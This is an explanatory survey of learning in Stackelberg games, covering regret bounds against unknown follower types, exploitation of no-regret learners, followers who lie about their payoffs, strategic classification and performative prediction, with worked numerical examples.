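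If the leader sees only the follower's reply, she may have to give up some payoff to learn his type. At three quarters both types play Right, so she earns 3.25 every time and learns nothing about which type she faces. To check whether reluctant followers have become rare, she must sometimes play one half, and she then earns 1.75 less from each reluctant follower she meets. Balcan and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks and run these tests in a few random rounds of each block. They need only k tests per block, because the payoff of every coverage depends on the same k type frequencies. Regret then grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

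These guarantees take a long time to become useful. With ten targets, five types and payoffs between −1 and 1, the first bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 200,000 attacks. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a better bound of 2√(k/T) for payoffs between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on the number of targets and reaches 0.1 after 2,000 attacks. Under this method, the defender adds a random number of imaginary attackers to the record and plays the coverage that would have been best against the padded record. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) uses the DOBSS solver to find that coverage. Even 2,000 attacks are far more than any airport will see. Blum and colleagues concede that learning by trial is questionable against terrorists but consider it reasonable against smugglers.

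The leader also needs a list of possible types to keep her regret low. Suppose each follower gives the reply she wants only if p lies in a certain interval. A coin toss decides whether the first follower's interval is the lower or upper half of the range, another decides which half of that interval is the second follower's, and so on. Some fixed p satisfies every follower, but the leader can't expect to guess correctly more than half the time. Her expected regret over T rounds is therefore T/2, even though she sees each type afterwards. Balcan and colleagues prove a result of this kind with fewer than 2^(T+1) types.

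### When the leader sees only the reply

A defender may not know every type's payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) covers the case where she knows neither the payoffs nor how common each type is. Here the types are drawn at random with fixed probabilities. What she can learn depends on whether she sees the follower's type after each round or only his action.

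In a simplified version of the argument, the leader has two actions and plays the first with probability p. She earns 1 if the follower plays Middle and 0 otherwise, and he plays Middle only if p lies in one particular interval out of 1,024 equal ones. She doesn't know which. If there is only one type of follower, he plays Left when p is too low and Right when it is too high, so binary search finds the interval in about ten trials. Now add a second, equally common type who has the same interval but swaps Left and Right. Outside the interval, the leader sees Left and Right equally often whether p is too low or too high, so she can't tell which way to move. She has to try the intervals one at a time, or two at a time by testing the points where they meet, and even the faster method can take about 500 trials.

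If the leader also sees the follower's type, binary search works again, because she can use the first type's replies alone. Each trial takes about two rounds, since she has to wait for that type to appear.

Bollini and colleagues' own construction has three leader actions and three types, whose replies rotate in the same way. The hidden region is one of many small triangles, whose number quadruples with each extra binary digit in the payoffs. Regret under action feedback can therefore grow exponentially with the number of digits, even with very few actions. They describe no-regret learning as unattainable in this setting, but the theorem covers only games that last about as many rounds as there are triangles. A leader with far more time could try every triangle and play the right one from then on, though no real game lasts that long when the payoffs have many digits.

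The construction also depends on the types being equally common. If the first type made up 55% of followers, the leader would see Left slightly more often when p was too low than when it was too high, and could tell which was the case by repeating each trial a few hundred times. The theorem only rules out a guarantee for every game, so some methods could still do well when types are unbalanced.

When the leader does see the types, Bollini and colleagues' algorithm works in stages, each with a tolerance ε half as large as the last:

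1. It plays one of the remaining commitments about 1/ε² times to estimate how common each type is, and ignores types too rare to matter.
2. It learns the regions of the other types with Bacchiocchi and colleagues' method, repeating each commitment until the right type appears.
3. It discards every commitment that is worse than the best by more than a multiple of ε.

A stage lasts about 1/ε² rounds, and each round adds about ε to the regret, so the whole stage adds about 1/ε. By round T, the tolerance ε has fallen to around 1/√T, so the total regret is about √T. This is the best possible growth in T, but the regret still rises exponentially with the number of leader actions.

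### Several followers at once

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it helps a leader to know the followers' payoffs. The leader faces several followers in each round, knows the payoffs of every type and has to learn only how likely the types are. Over T rounds, her regret grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if she observes only the followers' actions. She doesn't have to search for the points where each type changes his reply, because she knows them in advance.

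With many followers, as with many types, most combinations of replies can never occur, so the leader's problem is easier than the number of combinations suggests. Ten followers with two types each and three actions have about 3.5 billion combinations of replies, but at most 41 of them are possible if the leader has two actions. This assumes that no follower's payoff depends on what the others do, which would be false for drivers choosing routes on the same roads.

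Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes change from round to round, in any order. In the three-target game, an attacker who can strike twice makes a large difference:

| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Loss if he strikes once | Loss if he strikes twice |
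|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 1.90 | 6.86 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0 | 2.55 | 3.55 |

An attacker with two strikes hits targets 1 and 2 under the first coverage. The second coverage makes target 2 slightly less attractive than target 3, so he hits targets 1 and 3 instead. The second coverage is better for the defender if more than about one in six attackers strike twice, and the defender has to learn from experience whether they do.

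In Chen and colleagues' model, the defender sees only her total payoff in each round, which doesn't reveal who attacked. She can still estimate the payoff of every coverage. Each payoff is a weighted sum of the numbers of attackers of each type and strength, so the payoffs of a few well-chosen coverages determine all the others. She plays those few at random now and then, which gives her estimates that are right on average. Her regret over T rounds grows with √T, without the logarithmic factors of earlier methods, and no algorithm can do better in this model. She must know every type's payoffs, so the result doesn't contradict Bollini and colleagues'.

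## What happens when the follower is also learning, or is lying?

The previous section's methods assume a follower who neither learns nor lies. If he runs a learning algorithm that the leader knows, she can plan a sequence of moves that exploits it. If he realises that she is learning about him, he can give her false answers.

### Followers who learn from past rounds

Suppose the two players meet for T rounds, and after each one the follower sees what the leader played, though never her probabilities. Let iₜ be her action and jₜ his in round t, and let F(i, j) again be his payoff. His regret is how much more the best single action would have earned him:

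max over k of Σₜ [F(iₜ, k) − F(iₜ, jₜ)].

As before, he is no-regret if his average regret goes to zero, however she plays.

Many standard algorithms are also mean-based, which means that they almost always pick an action with one of the best records so far. Let Sₜ(k) be the total that action k would have earned him in the first t rounds. A mean-based follower plays k with probability at most γ whenever

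Sₜ(k) < Sₜ(j) − γT for some other action j,

where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. One example is multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of an action each time that action does well.

Swap regret is a stricter test, because it allows a different replacement for each action, such as Middle for every Right and Right for every Left. If π(j) is the replacement for j, swap regret is

max over π of Σₜ [F(iₜ, π(jₜ)) − F(iₜ, jₜ)].

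A follower whose average swap regret goes to zero is also no-regret, since π may replace every action with the same one.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions a leader can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg value against any no-regret follower. In every round she plays her optimal commitment, adjusted slightly so that one action is strictly best for the follower. He can then play his other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds, because each such round adds to his regret.

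### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

The leader can sometimes do much better against a mean-based follower by changing her strategy partway through. The game below is Deng and colleagues' example, with one small payoff set to 0.1.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader does best when she plays Bottom and the follower plays Right, which gives her 2. But the follower plays Right only if she plays Bottom with probability between 1/11 and 1/2, and even at 1/2 she earns 2 and −2 equally often, which averages 0. She gets 0 if the follower plays Left and −2 if he plays Middle, so her Stackelberg value is 0.

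Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the follower always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | She plays | He plays | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

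The leader averages 0.9 per round. Middle is the follower's best response in the last 450 rounds, but it did so badly in the first half that its cumulative payoff only catches up with Right's at the very end. A real mean-based algorithm shifts its probabilities gradually, which reduces the leader's total by a fraction that approaches zero as the game gets longer.

The follower has no regret, because he earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned him more. But his swap regret is 450, because he would have gained 1 in each of the last 450 rounds by playing Middle instead of Right.

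The leader has to fit her plan to the length of the game. If she kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the follower would switch to Middle and she would lose 2 per round. She could keep him playing Right by mixing almost half and half, but then she would earn only about 0 per round, and her average payoff would slowly fall back towards the Stackelberg value.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, give a linear program for the most a leader can earn against any no-regret follower. In this game, that maximum is 22/21, or about 1.05 per round. They prove that some no-regret algorithm lets the leader earn that much in every game, but that in some games no mean-based algorithm does.

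Followers who explore can also be exploited. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a follower who sees only the payoffs of the actions he takes and picks the action with the highest optimistic payoff estimate. The leader first rewards the action she wants, which raises his estimate of it, and then switches to a strategy that suits her better. The paper proves that this earns her more than the Stackelberg value in one class of games, but does not claim that it works in every game.

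The trick needs a follower with at least three actions. With only two, there are three ways to swap: replace everything with the first action, replace everything with the second, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a no-regret follower also has no swap regret. In the matrix game, the leader can play Bottom for 500 rounds and then Top for 500, and a mean-based follower will play Right throughout. The leader earns 3 per round in the first half and 4 in the second, an average of 3.5, and no other plan can beat that by more than a vanishing amount.

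### Why swap regret protects the follower

If the follower has no swap regret, the leader's average payoff is at most her Stackelberg value V in every game. To see why, take the rounds in which he played Right, and let x be the leader's average mixture over those rounds. If Right is a best response to x, she could have committed to x in a single game and had him reply with Right, so her average payoff in those rounds is at most V. If Right is not a best response to x, he could have gained by swapping it for a better response, and that gain counts towards his swap regret. The same argument applies to each of his actions.

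Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, completes the argument by showing that if the follower's reply earns him r less than his best reply would, the leader's payoff is at most V + C·r, where the constant C depends on the game. Averaged over his actions, her payoff is at most V plus C times his average swap regret, which goes to zero.

In the three-column game, this follower would escape the trap soon after round 550, because he keeps a separate record for the rounds in which he plays Right, and in those rounds Middle is ahead from the start. The usual way to build such an algorithm is to run a separate no-regret algorithm for each action and use it to limit regret over the rounds in which the follower plays that action. With k actions, this raises the bound on average regret by a factor of about √k, which is modest when k is small.

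Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse. If a follower's algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of T payoffs, there is a game in which the leader can earn R/2 more over T rounds than T times her Stackelberg value. In this game, the leader's actions can reproduce that sequence, and her payoff is half of what the follower would gain from the best swap. A follower who best responds never gains from a swap, so her Stackelberg value is at most 0, but against this algorithm she earns R/2. Because the game is built for a particular algorithm and payoff sequence, the theorem doesn't mean that every algorithm with swap regret is unsafe in every game.

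### What this costs the players

The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to plan any of this. If she has to learn them, a mean-based follower reveals them slowly, because of the same long memory that lets an informed leader exploit him. After 500 rounds of Top in the matrix game, he needs 500 rounds of Bottom before he will consider Right. Each new test has to outweigh everything that came before, and if each one doubles the length of the record, 20 tests take about a million rounds. Brown and colleagues describe games in which finding the Stackelberg strategy takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based algorithm, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret follower.

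A player who uses a no-swap-regret algorithm may also give up the chance to lead. If both players in the matrix game use one, they end up near the game's only correlated equilibrium, Top and Left, where the leader earns 2. She could earn 3.5 by dropping the algorithm and committing. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two such players would gain by switching to a Stackelberg strategy.

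The protection can also take effect very slowly. Hartline warns that C may be enormous, and gives a game in which the leader earns 1 if she plays Up and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns a small amount ε if he plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. Her Stackelberg value is 0, but if his average regret is r, she may earn up to r/ε per round. If ε is 0.01, he must bring his average regret down to 0.001 to hold her to 0.1 per round, which takes a million rounds if his regret falls as 1/√T. He loses at most 0.01 per round, so the delay matters more to someone who cares what the leader earns, such as a regulator, than to him.

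In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), one seller sets prices with a no-regret algorithm, and a rival then chooses the pricing policy that earns the most against it. Prices end up at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers profit.

The rival can keep prices high without making threats or even reacting to the first seller. Suppose buyers will pay up to 1 and the goods cost nothing to make. The rival draws his price at random, and the probability that it exceeds p is 1/(ep) for any p from 1/e up to 1. The first seller then earns about 0.37 on average at any price in that range, so a slight adjustment by the rival is enough to steer the first seller to a price close to 1. Both sellers earn about 0.37 and the average price is about 0.74, whereas competition would push it towards 0. The fractions the paper proves are smaller,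 but its numerical results also point to at least 0.74. If both sellers had no swap regret, prices would fall to the competitive level.

### Types and games with several moves

A follower with several types might try to protect himself by running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which the leader still earns well above her Stackelberg value.

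The follower's strategy is now a plan that assigns an action to each type, and different mixtures of plans can produce the same behavior for each type. Suppose each of two types plays A half the time and B half the time. The follower could be tossing a coin between "both play A" and "both play B", or between "the first plays A, the second B" and the reverse. A rule that swaps whole plans may treat these two cases very differently, so swap regret has several possible definitions. The same problem arises in games with several moves, such as poker and bargaining.

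*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that works, called profile swap regret. It splits the average record of play into pairs of one leader strategy and one follower strategy, and measures how much the follower would gain overall by best responding to the leader's strategy in each pair. It uses the split that makes this gain smallest. A follower is safe from exploitation in these games if and only if his average profile swap regret goes to zero.

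Computing the follower's profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even when the only complication is that players have private types. A polynomial-time algorithm can still keep this regret within about √T over T rounds, because the follower can steer the record towards the region where the regret is zero without computing his distance from it.

### Followers who forecast

A follower may also protect himself by predicting the leader's strategy and best responding to the prediction. His predictions are calibrated if each one matches her average play over the rounds in which he makes it. For example, when he predicts a 60% chance of Bottom, she plays Bottom about 60% of the time.

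Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, proved that a leader who faces such a follower can earn her Stackelberg value V in the long run, and no more. She can't earn more because, in the rounds that share a forecast, her average strategy matches the forecast and he plays a best response to it. She can reach V without knowing his payoffs at the start, even though he never sees her strategy. The follower in the three-column game was badly calibrated. He played Right for 450 rounds while she always played Bottom, although Right is a best response only if Bottom has a probability of at most one half.

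Full calibration is hard to achieve when the leader has many actions, because the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require only that the forecasts be right on average over the rounds in which the follower takes a given action. The error then depends on the number of actions the follower has, not the number the leader has, and the follower still has no swap regret. How fast the leader learns depends on how quickly the follower's forecasts adapt when she changes her strategy.

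### Followers who lie

In the previous section, the leader used binary search to find that the follower in the matrix game switches from Left to Right when the probability of Bottom reaches one half. Suppose that he instead answers Left until the probability reaches 0.99. A follower who gets only about 0.01 from Right against Bottom would give the same answers, so she cannot detect the lie. She settles on 0.99 and earns 3.01 instead of 3.5, while he gets 0.99 instead of 0.5. Once she has settled, Right really is his best response, so he loses nothing by keeping up the lie.

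*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can lie about his payoffs to make the leader settle on any outcome that gives her at least her maximin payoff, the amount she can guarantee whatever he does. For any such outcome, he can compute in polynomial time fake payoffs that make every other commitment look no better to her. He can't push her below her maximin payoff, because she could play her maximin strategy instead. To find his best lie, he solves one linear program for each of his actions, maximising his true payoff while keeping hers at or above the maximin level. In the matrix game, that level is 2 and the most he can get is 1, so pretending to switch at 0.99 is nearly optimal.

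The gain can be much larger than that. In one of their examples, the follower has a safe action that always gives him 0.01, and if he is honest he ends up with 0.01. If he pretends that it gives him 0.99, he ends up with 0.99, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.99 to 0.01. To lie this way, the follower has to know the leader's payoffs, which an honest follower does not need.

The follower has fewer ways to lie if the leader knows the possible types and the follower can only imitate one of them. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one ranger, two conservation areas and two equally likely types of poacher.

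| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger, guarded** | 1 | 0.99 |
| **Ranger, unguarded** | −1 | −1 |
| **Poacher A, unguarded** | 3 | 1/3 |
| **Poacher B, unguarded** | 1 | 1 |
| **Either poacher, guarded** | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should guard area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then gets 0 from either area, and because ties are broken in the ranger's favour, he strikes area 1 and she earns 0.5. Against type B, she should guard each area half the time, which earns her 0. But if type A behaves like type B while she is learning, she guards area 1 only half the time. He strikes it and gets 1 instead of 0, and she gets 0 instead of 0.5.

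She can prevent this by guarding area 1 slightly more than half the time when she thinks she is facing type B. This breaks the tie against herself, since a real type B then strikes area 2, and it lowers her payoff by about 0.005. A type A who kept up the imitation would also have to strike area 2, where he loses about 1/3 on average, so he does better to be honest. Her average payoff is then just under 0.25, compared with 0 if she ignored the lie.

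Gan and colleagues find that, in general, the leader's best set of strategies is hard even to approximate, unless she uses lotteries over strategies that give no type of follower a reason to lie. The same pattern holds for a leader who asks followers to report their types.

A follower's lie doesn't always hurt the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players get −2 if both defect and −1 if both cooperate. A leader who knows that the follower will defect whatever she does will defect too. If the follower convinces her that he slightly prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, she will commit to cooperating almost all the time, and both get about −1.

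### Reacting slowly to a far-sighted follower

Lying during learning usually lowers the follower's payoff in that round. In the binary search on the matrix game, the second trial puts the probability of Bottom at 0.75. He loses 0.5 by answering Left, but the search then moves up, and he gets 0.25 more in every later round than if he had been honest. Lying is worthwhile if he cares enough about the future. Suppose he values a payoff n rounds ahead at δⁿ times its size, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. The later gains are then worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to him, more than the 0.5 he loses, so he lies.

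Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the leader wait before she acts on what she learns. If she ignores each answer for D rounds and his payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie can gain him at most

δᴰ / (1 − δ),

so he will never give up more than that amount to mislead her. With δ = 0.9 and a delay of 66 rounds, the limit is about 0.01. He may still lie in the matrix game when the probability of Bottom is within 0.005 of one half, because there the two replies are worth almost the same to him. Everywhere else he answers honestly. The leader can therefore set the probability at 0.51 and earn 3.49.

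The leader's learning method has to tolerate these remaining errors, which occur near the boundaries between the follower's replies. Haghtalab and colleagues designed Clinch, a method that does this for security games. It also reduced the number of trials needed, which now grows roughly linearly with the number of targets. They apply the same approach to pricing and to people who alter their data to pass a classifier.

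Waiting slows the leader down. The simplest way to wait is to run D copies of the learning method in turn, so that each copy acts once every D rounds, but this can multiply her regret by D. Collecting the follower's answers in batches gives lower regret. In a security game with n targets, her total regret with batching grows as n(log T + 1/(1 − δ)), ignoring some logarithms.

The defence gets weaker as the follower becomes more patient. With δ = 0.99, the leader needs to wait about 917 rounds to bring the limit down to 0.01, and if the follower doesn't discount the future at all, no delay is long enough. The leader also may not know how patient he is. For security games and pricing, she can run several versions of the method with longer and longer delays and combine what they learn, but her regret will be larger.

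## How can a classifier be designed for people who adapt to it?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as loan applications into those to approve and those to reject. Designers usually fit the rule to past cases and expect new ones to look similar, but people who know the rule can change the traits it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents could then fill the attic with unread books to improve their child's chance of admission.

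The designer is a Stackelberg leader who commits to a rule. Each person is a follower who changes the features the rule measures if approval is worth the effort or expense.

### A cut-off that allows for gaming

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.6 deserve approval. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the displayed score costs 5 per unit, so nobody raises it by more than 0.2.

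| Published cut-off | True score needed for approval | Wrong decisions | Who pays to raise their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | Undeserving people between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10% | Everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | None | Deserving people between 0.6 and 0.8 |

The best cut-off is 0.8, which classifies everyone correctly if the person at exactly 0.6, who is indifferent, chooses to pay. But half of the deserving people have to buy a better score to be accepted. Someone at 0.7 pays 0.5, and someone at 0.6 pays 1, which leaves him no better off than if he had been rejected. Applicants spend 0.1 each on average under all three cut-offs, so raising the cut-off moves the expense from undeserving people to deserving ones without reducing it.

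A lottery would avoid the cost of gaming. If the chance of approval rose steadily from 0 at a score of 0.6 to 1 at 0.8, raising a score by 0.1 would cost 0.5 and raise the chance of approval by 0.5, so nobody would gain by gaming. The person at 0.7 would be as well off as under the cut-off of 0.8, but the designer would wrongly reject 10% of all applicants.

### Spam filters

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies the idea to spam filtering. The filter scores an email by adding up weights for the words in it. A single player, representing all senders, sees the weights and rewrites the emails to lower their scores, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The sender's best reply is to shift each email along the direction of the filter's weights. The learner's problem, which contains the sender's problem, therefore reduces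 to a single optimization problem with one extra unknown per training email, and standard software can find a locally optimal filter.

The filter was tested on four collections of emails sorted by date. Each method learned from 400 emails drawn from the oldest 4,000 and was then tested for accuracy on 20 successive blocks of later emails per collection, or 80 blocks in all.

| Compared with | Blocks where the Stackelberg filter was significantly better | Blocks where it was significantly worse |
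|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores adaptation | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression, another standard classifier | 57 | 5 |
| Filter that assumes senders only want to hurt the learner | 48 | 9 |
| Filter based on a Nash equilibrium | 16 | 14 |

Most methods did about equally well on the collection that covered only three months, probably because spam had hardly changed in that time. The advantage over standard classifiers also shrank as the training set grew. The spammers had never seen any of these filters, so the test shows that the Stackelberg filter worked well on later spam, but not that it correctly predicted how spammers would respond to it.

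The near tie with the Nash filter is harder to interpret. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) developed the Nash approach in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. It assumes that senders act without seeing the filter, while the Stackelberg approach assumes that they see it. Real spammers can probe a filter but rarely know it exactly, so neither assumption quite fits.

### A general method, and what it assumes

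In the model of Hardt and colleagues, each person can change his own data, and the designer has only a sample of cases with known answers. Their main assumption is that the cost of a change is separable. In the simplest version, every set of features x has a number g(x), and the cost of moving from x to y is g(y) − g(x), or zero if that is negative. If g is the price of the books a family owns, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, however the family got the first 50.

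If approval is worth V, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each possible cut-off s on the price, it counts the mistakes the designer would make in her sample by accepting everyone whose true features have a price above s − V.
2. It publishes the cut-off with the fewest mistakes.

A designer needs to consider only cut-offs because a person who wants approval looks only for the accepted features that take the least effort to reach. If these features are the same under two rules, the rules approve the same people, however complicated they are.

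This makes the problem easy, but the assumed costs then determine how much each feature counts, and the sample determines only the cut-off. A feature that anyone can fake at no cost gets no weight, however well it predicted the outcome before people adapted. The resulting classifier is close to the best possible against people with those costs, but even the best one may perform poorly.

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They set the costs by hand, at values they call rather arbitrary, and simulated the spammers' responses. Their classifier beat a support vector machine even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

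If costs are not separable, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) shows that when the published boundary is curved, people's responses can make the effective boundary simpler or more complex.

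### Updating the rule round by round

A designer who doesn't know people's costs can publish a rule, watch the responses and adjust. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, study a designer who sees only the altered features and, afterwards, whether the person deserved approval. To measure her performance, they use Stackelberg regret, which differs from ordinary regret in one respect. Let ℓ(r, s) be the share of mistakes that rule r makes on people who have adapted to rule s. If similar people arrive in each of T rounds and the designer publishes r₁, r₂ and so on, then:

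- ordinary regret is Σₜ ℓ(rₜ, rₜ) − min over r of Σₜ ℓ(r, rₜ);
- Stackelberg regret is Σₜ ℓ(rₜ, rₜ) − min over r of Σₜ ℓ(r, r).

Ordinary regret judges an alternative rule on data that people produced in response to a different one. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, show how badly this can mislead, using an example with two rules:

| | Mistakes by rule A | Mistakes by rule B |
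|---|---|---|
| **People adapt to A** | 20% | 5% |
| **People adapt to B** | 90% | 25% |

Rule A is better because its error rate is 20% when people adapt to it, while B's is 25%. But on the data a designer collects while using A, B would have had an error rate of only 5%. If she switches to B, people adapt and her error rate rises to 25%. On the new data, A would have done far worse, so she has no ordinary regret and stays with B even though it is the worse rule. Chen and colleagues prove that in this game no sequence of rules can keep both ordinary regret and Stackelberg regret low. Rule A is like Bottom in the matrix game, which looks inferior against any fixed reply but is worth committing to.

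Dong and colleagues keep Stackelberg regret low by assuming that people want the highest score they can get and that the cost of changing their features rises smoothly, for example with the square of the change. The designer's loss is then a convex function of her rule, so she can try small variations and move towards those that reduce the loss, without getting stuck at a rule that is only locally best. Dong and colleagues also assume that only undeserving people adapt, because they think a spam filter should not rely on honest senders gaming it. This assumption can lead to errors in the loan example, where every cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 misjudges 20% of applicants if deserving people never raise their scores.

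When people care only about passing or failing, a small change in the rule can make the loss jump. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, GRINDER, handles this case by using a limit on how far people can change their scores. Suppose the limit is 0.1. Someone who displays 0.5 then has a true score between 0.4 and 0.6, and would have displayed a score between 0.3 and 0.7 under any other rule. The designer therefore knows that a cut-off of 0.2 would have accepted this person and one of 0.8 would have rejected them, without having tried either. GRINDER uses such inferences to divide the possible rules into smaller and smaller regions, and its regret grows roughly with √T.

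### The slower side leads

These models assume that people respond before the designer changes her rule again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates more slowly is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt their emails to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do better to anticipate how it will react. Ride-sharing drivers have similarly logged off together to make fares rise.

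The designer and the people can both be better off when the people lead. In a simple model, a person's outcome equals their true feature plus noise, and the designer predicts it as a weight times the feature they display. True features have mean 0 and variance 1. People want high predictions and can raise their displayed feature by up to 2.

| | How far people raise the feature | Designer's weight | Designer's loss beyond the noise | Average rise in the prediction |
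|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer leads** | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| **People lead** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If people raise the feature by m, the designer's best weight is 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is m times that weight, or m/(1 + m²), which is highest when m is 1. People who lead therefore hold back so that the designer won't lower the weight too far. If the designer leads, the weight is already fixed, so they have no reason to hold back.

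This is consistent with the rule that a leader who can mix does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. Here a weight of 0.2 and a rise of 2 form a Nash equilibrium, so the designer gains nothing by leading, though she would do better by following a population that restrains itself.

But the applicants have to hold back together. One applicant among thousands barely affects the designer's weight, so he gains by raising his feature by the full 2 while the others hold back. If everyone reasons this way, the outcome is the same as when the designer leads. The ride-sharing drivers had to coordinate, which scattered loan applicants would find difficult.

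### Stable rules and optimal rules

A designer who retrains whenever the data change may arrive at a rule that retraining leaves alone. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a rule stable and distinguish it from an optimal one. Their framework covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, including all the cases above. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using rule θ, and ℓ is now the loss on a single case z, then:

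- an optimal rule minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ);
- a stable rule θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ*), the data it has itself produced.

The optimal rule is the leader's Stackelberg commitment, because she takes people's responses into account when choosing it. A stable rule only has to leave her with no reason to change it once people have responded. In Chen and colleagues' example, rule A is optimal and rule B is stable.

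Retraining can also stop short of the optimum in the loan example. Suppose the bank starts with a cut-off of 0.6. Undeserving people move to exactly 0.6, so the bank raises the cut-off slightly, and they follow. This continues until about 0.7, where half of the people at the cut-off deserve approval. Raising it further would then seem to reject as many good applicants as bad ones, so the bank stops, with 10% of its decisions wrong. A bank that anticipated the response would raise the cut-off to 0.8 and make no wrong decisions.

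An optimal rule can have its own drawback, as a version of Perdomo and colleagues' main example shows. A bank predicts each applicant's chance of repayment, and a higher prediction brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment more likely. If the bank predicts 50%, strong applicants repay 70% of the time and weak applicants 30%. For both groups, every 10 points added to the prediction raise repayment by 2 points.

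| | Prediction for strong applicants | They repay | Prediction for weak applicants | They repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable rule** | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| **Optimal rule** | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.1833 |

Retraining quickly approaches the stable rule, with the prediction for strong applicants moving from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and on towards 75%. The optimal rule has a lower error because its exaggerated predictions push both groups towards outcomes that are easier to predict, partly by making weak applicants less likely to repay. A bank that wants its forecasts to match actual repayment rates should prefer the stable rule here.

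Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and small changes in the rule change the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, every stable rule is close to every optimal one. A hard cut-off meets neither set of conditions.

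*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no-regret learning leads to a generalised form of stability however people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find stable mixtures of rules after trying relatively few. Neither result guarantees a good outcome, because a stable rule can have the highest possible loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that this can happen even when a predictor's forecasts match the outcomes it causes. Researchers still often aim for stability because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, it is easier to verify and takes only retraining.

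### Real improvement, secret rules and human error

All the cut-offs in the loan example rest on the assumption that raising a score changes nothing about the person. But a student can raise his grades by studying as well as by cheating. If applicants could raise their scores only by becoming more reliable, a cut-off of 0.6 would be right, because everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 would improve enough to deserve approval, whereas none of them would improve under a cut-off of 0.8. A designer needs to know which features people can raise only by improving, and she can't learn that from past correlations. One branch of the field uses causal models to design rules that reward improvement.

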